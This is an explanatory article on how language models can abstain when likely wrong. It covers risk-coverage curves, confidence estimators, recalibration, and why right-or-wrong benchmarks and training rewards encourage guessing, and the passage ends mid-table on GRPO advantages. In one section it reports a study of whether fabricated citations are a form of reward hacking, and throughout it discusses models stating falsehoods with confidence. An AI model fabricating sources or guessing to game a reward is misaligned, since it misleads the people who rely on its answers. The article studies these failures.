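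Suppose a model answers five questions. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table compares this ranking with two other rankings of the same answers.

| Coverage | Risk, original ranking | Risk, both errors last | Risk, errors first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
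| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which for a finite set of questions is the average of the risks at each step. Lower is better. Ranking these answers at random would give an expected area of 0.40, equal to the risk at full coverage.

The area depends heavily on the model's most confident answers, because an early error raises the risk at every later step. In the example, an error in first place adds more than eleven times as much to the area as one in last place. The original ranking and the one in the last column have areas of 0.20 and 0.50, but they have the same risk at any coverage of 60% or more. If the intended coverage is known, the risk at that coverage is more informative than the area.

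The area also mixes accuracy with the ability to rank answers. A model with a 10% error rate and a random ranking has an expected area of 0.10, which is better than the 0.13 in the table for a perfect ranking of less accurate answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) deals with this by comparing a classifier's curve with the best possible curve at the same accuracy, which comes from ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. It also mentions that some researchers prefer another measure, the AUROC. The AUROC of a confidence score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 5/6 for the original ranking and 1/2 for the one with errors first and last.

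Computing an area also requires a score that ranks the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that has learned to abstain but has no such score gives only one point on the graph.

### Does a learned rejector choose better?

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) thought it reasonable to assume that the best results would require training the classifier and the rejector together. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) argues for this with the example of two students preparing for an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which they must answer five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably do better, and a network trained with the option to skip some inputs might gain in the same way.

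SelectiveNet is a neural network with three outputs on top of a shared body. The first predicts the label, and the second, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether to accept the input. Training minimises the average loss on accepted examples and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target. The third output is used only during training and predicts the label for every example, including those the network would reject. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of the examples before it had learned useful features, and that subset might be the wrong one.

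On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared SelectiveNet with a threshold on softmax response, the highest probability that an ordinary network assigns to any class. At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43%, against 2.89% for softmax response. At 70% coverage, the risks were 0.32% and 0.42%, respectively.

Neither method matched its target coverage without adjustment. With a 70% target, SelectiveNet answered 77% of the test images, while a softmax threshold set on the training images accepted 60%. Resetting the threshold on held-out images largely corrects this and requires no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right. The risks above are for models with this correction.

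SelectiveNet's lower risk could come from its rejector or its classifier, because joint training changes both. To separate the two effects, one can keep the trained network, ignore its acceptance output and rank the images by the softmax response of its label output. Research published in 2023 found that selecting by the classifier's own scores gave better results than using the learned rejector, at every coverage and on every dataset tested. The advantage of methods with learned rejection came from training a better classifier, and their rejectors made their results worse. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets and again found that SelectiveNet did better with softmax response as the selector. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for language models trained to abstain.

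Softmax response can also fail. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found that some of the most accurate classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were very poor at detecting their own mistakes. Dividing the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities by a measure of their overall size, then using the highest result as the confidence score, greatly improved the ranking of answers by confidence. This required no retraining and didn't change the labels it predicted. A learned rejector should therefore get credit for choosing better only if it beats a well-chosen score from the same classifier at the same coverage.

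## How can one tell that a model's answer is likely wrong?

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label, so the highest probability is a natural confidence score. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words or pieces of words that it produces one at a time. These probabilities don't directly give the probability that a whole answer is correct, so developers need a confidence estimator, a procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be correct.

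### From labels to sentences

A model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model is asked many times for the capital of France, and it replies "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "France's capital is Paris" 20%. The most common wording has a probability of only 40%, but 90% of the replies name Paris. Longer wordings also tend to be less probable, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%.

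Adding up the wordings that name Paris shows how often the model gives that answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary errors, which change from one reply to the next, from errors that a model repeats because its training text contained a common misconception. A model could repeat such a misconception in 99% of its replies.

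Free-text answers are also harder to grade. A simple grader checks whether the answer matches one on a list of accepted answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that such a grader had marked wrong. They had chosen the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't an estimate of the grader's error rate. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the grader. It agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 responses, and 25 of the 27 disagreements were correct answers that it had rejected. Rejecting correct answers makes a confidence estimator look more overconfident than it is.

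### Ranking and calibration

The AUROC, the ranking measure introduced earlier, compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs.

The hundred-question example has 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, which make 2,304 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher stated probability in 1,635 pairs, and the two probabilities are equal in 514. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.82. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

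The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. The table compares the original probabilities with two alternatives for the same answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The last column assumes an error penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

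| Stated probabilities | AUROC | Brier score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50% and 20% | 0.82 | 0.152 | 40 |
| 64% for every answer | 0.50 | 0.230 | 28 |
| 45%, 25% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.274 | 0 |

The second model is calibrated, but no threshold would help it. The third ranks its answers as well as the first model does, but it abstains on every question because all its probabilities are half what they should be. Lowering its threshold to 25% would recover the 40 points.

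Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) observed this difference in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When trained only on trivia, the model made predictions for arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.93 but a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion task, the trivia-trained version had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

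### Five confidence estimators

| Estimator | What it requires | Extra cost per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Answers with one doubtful token among many likely ones |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query | Wrong answers that the model also rates as true |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Wrong answers given with the usual high percentage |
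| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simplest form | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them | The same wrong answer every time |
| Probe | Internal activations and graded answers | Almost none, after training | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of questions |

**Mean log-probability** averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

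s = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Averaging removes the automatic disadvantage of long answers, but it can hide a single doubtful token. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 have the same score as four tokens with probabilities of about 0.66 each, even if the 0.2 token is the year in a date.

It therefore helps to focus on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Averaging token scores over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.60, averaging over only the answer tokens gave 0.68, and using the lowest score among the answer tokens gave 0.75.

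**P(True)** comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is true. If ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the log-probabilities of the replies "True" and "False", then

P(True) = exp(ℓ_T) / (exp(ℓ_T) + exp(ℓ_F)).

Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, this score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Including 20 graded examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Models of every size found it easier to judge answers written by smaller models, which suggests that errors become harder to spot as the answering model improves.

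**Stated confidence** is a percentage that the model writes in its reply, so it works even with a chatbot that shows only text. Terven and colleagues cite earlier research that found these percentages were often too high and that different ways of asking for them brought uneven improvement. When the percentages are coarse, many answers share the same value, which limits the choice of threshold for abstaining. Developers can train a model to state better probabilities.

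**Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other, given the question. A second language model made these comparisons. If a share p_c of the answers falls into group c, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

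One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein. Then

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| One meaning in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Two meanings, five answers each | 0.69 |
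| Three meanings, with seven, two and one answers | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give the first row an entropy of 2.30, the same as the last. The third row has a higher entropy than the second even though its most common answer appears more often, so entropy isn't a direct substitute for the probability of being correct. Entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer, so a filter would give the same score whether the model returned G12C or G12D.

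The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

**A probe** is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations. The usual version is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Orgad and colleagues found that the choice of token mattered. On TriviaQA, their probe of the Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself. Finding the answer tokens usually takes another language model. GPT-4o located them with about 97% accuracy in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026).

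Comparisons of these estimators have given different results. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' more recent tests, a probe was the most consistent estimator overall on models trained for accuracy. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since Farquhar and colleagues used 400 examples per dataset and Zhang and colleagues used several thousand.

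### Mistakes the model makes every time

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose the ten sampled answers agree for each of the 50 questions in the top row of the hundred-question example. The five wrong answers in that row then have an entropy of 0, like the 45 correct ones, so no entropy threshold can be expected to bring the selective risk below 10%. Asking the model to check its answer may not help either, because the check relies on the same mistaken knowledge.

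Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by how the answers varied, and trained probes to recognise each type from the model's activations. Questions with more than ten different answers were easy to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90. Those where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer were much harder, at 0.59–0.67. This suggests that consistent errors are harder to detect from activations, although the probes predicted the type of question and not whether a particular answer was correct.

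The activations still contain some information that agreement between samples misses. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy sometimes rose by 30–40 percentage points on questions where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. If the right answer never appears among the samples, an outside source, such as a search engine, may be the only way to expose the error.

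### Recalibrating a score

If a score ranks answers well but its values are wrong, a developer can recalibrate it on held-out answers. For P(True), let z = ℓ_T − ℓ_F. A standard method computes

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

and chooses α and β to fit which held-out answers were correct. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, for example, a raw P(True) of 95% becomes 62%, and one of 80% becomes 42%. As long as α is positive, the ranking stays the same.

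Terven and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's confidence using 500 held-out TriviaQA answers, with the model's extended reasoning turned off. On new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. But the recalibrated confidence was rarely high enough to pass a strict threshold, and a filter set at 85% released only two of 2,000 answers.

Better ranking requires new information. Terven and colleagues fitted another curve of the same form to P(True), using 8,000 graded answers, and gained almost nothing. Fine-tuning a copy of the model as a checker on the same answers raised the AUROC to 0.852. The recalibrated checker released 21% of answers at the 85% threshold, and 11% of those were wrong.

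Kadavath and colleagues tried an even simpler correction on a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident. They divided the raw scores behind its probabilities by 2.5, which largely restored calibration on three tests.

### When the questions change

Recalibration assumes that future questions will resemble the held-out ones. Terven and colleagues applied their TriviaQA correction to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. At a threshold of 65%, 77% of the released answers were correct on TriviaQA, but only 37% were correct on NQ-Open.

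*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions were familiar, meaning they resembled the training questions, and half were unfamiliar questions from another dataset. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was correct about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. Withholding answers whose probability fell below a threshold therefore withheld too few answers to unfamiliar questions.

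A separate classifier predicted the model's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The classifier's training data included questions from a third dataset, to represent unfamiliar questions in general. With accuracy held at 80%, the classifier let the model answer 56% of questions, compared with 48% using the model's probabilities alone. Training the classifier only on familiar questions gave 54%, and perfectly ranking answers by whether they were correct would have given 75%. The classifier had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, because the model's probabilities already ranked answers adequately within each source. Most of the problem came from mixing sources.

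Some of the remaining overconfidence came from how answers were graded. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers to trivia questions that had been marked wrong, and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed from the expected answer only in where the quoted text began or ended. They also found that training the answering model on unanswerable questions barely helped it withhold wrong answers, which supports treating unanswerable questions and likely errors as separate problems.

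### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention uses held-out answers to choose a threshold that limits how often the system gives a wrong answer. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 999 graded held-out answers. The developer chooses the lowest threshold that would release at most 49 wrong ones. Even if the system also answers the next question wrongly, that makes at most 50 errors in 1,000 questions, or 5%. If every ordering of the 1,000 questions is equally likely, the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next one is at most 5%.

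As Terven and colleagues point out, this probability differs from the selective risk, which is the error rate among released answers. It is calculated over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A 5% limit therefore allows a selective risk of 6.25% at 80% coverage and 50% at 10% coverage, and a system that never answers satisfies any limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method bounds the selective risk with a stated confidence over possible sets of held-out answers. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over those sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold at which the risk exceeds the limit. Neither guarantee holds when the distribution of questions changes, as it does from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

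### Familiar names

Tracing the computation inside a model provides some evidence about whether it has the information needed to answer. In research published in 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude declines to answer by default, but that features that respond to familiar people or things can suppress this default. A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives two examples. The name "Michael Jordan" activates these features, which allows the model to answer. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even when the model lacks the requested fact.

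This mechanism would explain why a model can decline to discuss an invented person but guess about a real one, since it may have learned to recognise the name without learning the fact in question. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* likewise reports that the familiar-name circuits sometimes wrongly override the refusal. These are case studies, so they don't establish what share of errors arises this way.

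Orgad and colleagues used probes to predict whether a Mistral model's TriviaQA answers would be correct. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the answer itself. So much of the signal is present before the model answers, but the answer adds to it.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which can make the answer's token probabilities less informative. Zhang and colleagues tested the estimators on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. On TriviaQA at 78% coverage, 40% of the answers withheld by mean log-probability were wrong, compared with about 33% if the same number had been withheld at random. P(True) reached 66% and semantic entropy 84%, and the three methods ranked in the same order on two other datasets. Mean log-probability probably did poorly because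 the reasoning already contains the answer, so repeating it at the end has a high probability whether or not it is correct. A probe did about as well as semantic entropy without needing ten extra answers.

Training for accuracy can weaken these signals further. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a third model, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. The AUROC of mean log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially for Llama-3.1-8B, while the changes for Qwen3-8B were mostly modest. Probes refitted after the training held up better. Rescaling can't repair a loss of AUROC, so a developer who trains a model further should retest the ranking as well as recalibrate the probabilities.

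## Why do right-or-wrong benchmarks reward guessing?

Right-or-wrong benchmarks use binary grading, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why finished models still state falsehoods confidently. They say pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to state falsehoods, and accuracy benchmarks then discourage developers from removing it. They prove that the tendency arises in a simplified version of pretraining, and that guessing is the best strategy under binary grading. It is much less certain how much benchmark scores influence the models that companies release.

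### Why a pretrained model makes errors

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible texts, such as every possible statement of a person's birthday. Each text is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a distribution that contains no errors. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

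Kalai and colleagues compare producing texts with judging them. In the judging task, half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, it accepts a text as valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. With |V| valid texts, the theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

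Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof has two parts, one for each kind of mistake the judge can make. First, suppose the judge accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model produces an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Second, suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up a share r of the training distribution, and so r/2 of the task. The training distribution contains no errors, so all the rejected texts together also make up a share r of it, and the model must give them a total probability of at least r − δ. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the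 two parts gives the bound.

For example, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the judge accepts only texts with a probability above 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and misclassifies half the items. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to two decimal places.

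Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the training loss, so the model would not yet be at a minimum. This argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This calibration concerns how often the model produces certain texts, so a model can have a large δ and still state accurate percentages for its answers.

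A model that always abstains shows why δ matters. Suppose the training distribution gives the right date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20%. The model makes no errors, but it gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 20%, so δ is 0.8. The misclassification rate is 0.4, and the bound falls just below zero. The theorem therefore permits error-free models, but pretraining doesn't favour them, because they match the training text badly. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list, did arithmetic and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

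### Facts that appear only once

The birthday result applies this theorem to facts that follow no pattern. It uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact. To see why this predicts errors, suppose 20% of birthday mentions are the only mention of that birthday. If we removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contained that birthday. Similarly, a new question from the same source has about a 20% chance of asking for a birthday the model has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

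With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the following bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

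The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% in the same example. It memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen person, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. So it still names dates for people it has no information about, even though its training text includes "I don't know".

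The result assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text has no errors and that the test questions come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors if the training text contains errors or the test questions come from a different distribution. But many real facts are partly predictable. For instance, a name can be a clue to a nationality, so a model may guess an unseen fact correctly more often than the result allows.

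Some errors have other causes. Book and article titles usually appear many times in training text, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. In a similar example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one, which suggests that the error came from a poor counting method rather than a missing fact.

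Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first trained simple models on lists of facts about films. The models chose each item in a list from the item before it, so they might combine a real film with the wrong director. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

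They then fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false statements. In one test on the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% but barely changed the error rate on direct questions. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

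These experiments support the predicted relationship, though under much simpler conditions than large-model pretraining. The drop in false statements from repeating biographies is also hard to interpret, because a model can produce fewer of them by drawing more often on the biographies it has seen most. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound, reviewed the study for publication.

### Guessing under binary grading

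Further training could teach the model to abstain on facts it doesn't know, but binary grading gives it no incentive to. Suppose a question has n plausible answers, not counting abstentions, and the test-taker knows that at least one is correct. Whatever else the test-taker believes about the answers, their probabilities of being correct must add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/n. Giving that answer earns at least 1/n points on average, while abstaining always earns 0, so abstaining is never optimal.

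A random guess at an unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365. On 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, while a model that always abstains would score 0.

The proof also covers models that can search the web, because some searches will still find nothing useful. It doesn't cover questions that have no correct answer. If the benchmark marks every response to such a question as wrong, guessing and abstaining both score 0. If it accepts "I don't know" as the correct response, abstaining can be the better choice.

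### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine existing benchmarks, while the other two each rank models on a single benchmark. Three benchmarks appear on both combined leaderboards, so the four leaderboards cover ten different benchmarks in total.

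| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Partial on WildBench, none on the others |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

The nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining cover a wide range of tasks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests without an option to abstain. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix bugs in software, and an incorrect fix scores the same as admitting that it couldn't find a fix.

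WildBench uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. A fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so even here a partly false answer may score higher. This conclusion comes from the rubric's wording, so the actual scores could differ.

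Grading errors can also make guessing more attractive. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models to compare answers with a reference, and such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. The model being tested may then earn a point for a persuasive wrong answer, but not for abstaining.

Ten benchmarks chosen for their influence can't show what share of all benchmarks use binary grading. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of evaluations, some of which reward abstention. In one question from its safety tests, a Christian and a Muslim both fled from a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't know. But developers and the public mostly see the short leaderboards, which rarely give credit for abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same problem in another set of well-known benchmarks: MMLU,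 HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers. A model that stated 0% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they were all correct.

### What accuracy hides on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA without telling them how their responses would be scored. The results differ somewhat from the figures OpenAI published earlier for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini but show the same pattern. The last two columns, calculated from the first three, give the average score per 100 questions when errors are penalized.

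| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 5.6 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −17.8 | −56.2 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is better by 4.6 percentage points, or about 200 questions. It also gave about 2,400 more wrong answers, which is roughly twelve for each additional correct one. The two models have equal scores when

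16.0 − 20.8λ = 20.6 − 76.8λ,

which gives λ = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. With any larger penalty, GPT-5-mini has the higher score. A penalty of 0.08 corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 7.6%, so accuracy favours o4-mini only if a wrong answer does almost no harm.

GPT-5-mini still answered too often for most purposes. At λ = 1 it scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, and 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, since the models may differ in knowledge. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

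A second experiment kept each model the same and added a check. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table shows the results when the prompt had no scoring instructions. The percentages of wrong answers and the break-even penalties are approximate because they are calculated from published scores with only two decimal places.

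| Model | Correct, without and with check | Wrong, without and with check | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.3 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But at λ = 1, it improved every model's score. The check withheld some correct answers and prevented a larger number of errors, but accuracy reflects only the lost correct answers.

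### Do benchmark scores change the models?

Benchmarks can keep hallucinations common only if developers also choose training methods or models partly by their accuracy, and if these choices make the released models more willing to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. As evidence that the benchmarks matter, they point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of them. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) also describes fierce competition to top benchmarks. This evidence makes it plausible that benchmarks influence development, but it doesn't show how often a company has rejected a more cautious model because it was less accurate.

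OpenAI's summary of the work makes the narrower claim that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess, and acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini suggests that this motive isn't decisive, since the model abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini on that benchmark. Companies have other reasons to reduce errors, since false answers can harm their customers and their reputation. Accuracy benchmarks may still slow progress, but measuring the effect would require records of which models developers considered and why they chose one.

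Researchers could test whether selecting models by accuracy has the predicted effect. They could train many versions of a model, select some by accuracy and others by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often the selected versions abstain. To show that this effect occurs in practice, they would still need evidence about how companies choose among versions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the related idea that training after pretraining rewards answers for looking well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. The study compared twelve versions of openly available models from different training stages on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models,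 but not in the base models overall.

Naboulsi predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't, even after three more model versions gave the test more statistical power. The models may have fabricated more citations simply because they had learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The study is also only indirect evidence about public benchmarks, because it concerns training rewards.

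Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always continue the text and has no internal way to tell whether a statement is true. In their view, better incentives might change its style but couldn't teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which an external program prevented all false answers by checking claims against a structured database and blocking those that failed.

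Their criticism is partly misplaced, because Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining and blame benchmarks only for their persistence. The claim that a model can't identify when to abstain is also too strong. A model can generate "I don't know" just as it generates any other text. In the consistency experiment, which used no outside information to check answers, about two-thirds of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro withheld were wrong, compared with 28% of its responses overall. The database experiments show that an external check can work when the database contains the relevant facts, but they don't rule out other methods. Still, changing the incentives doesn't give a model new information, so it can't be expected to expose a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

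Ravikumar argues that benchmark reform is necessary but not sufficient. Ravikumar also says that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, which suggests that developers can make considerable progress before benchmarks change. The paper distinguishes how benchmarks influence which models companies release from how rewards influence models during training. A benchmark's scoring affects training directly only when developers also train on its questions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used for both evaluation and training, and a model trained on it with binary grading receives no reward for declining to answer.

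## What does a right-or-wrong training reward do to "I don't know"?

Developers who train a model on problems with checkable answers usually use a binary reward, which scores responses the same way binary grading does.

### From rewards to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, the model writes several responses, often eight, to the same question. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. It also limits how much a single step can change the model.

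The difference between a response's reward and the group's average is its group-relative advantage. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

The standard version, which Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. Under binary reward the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

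| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
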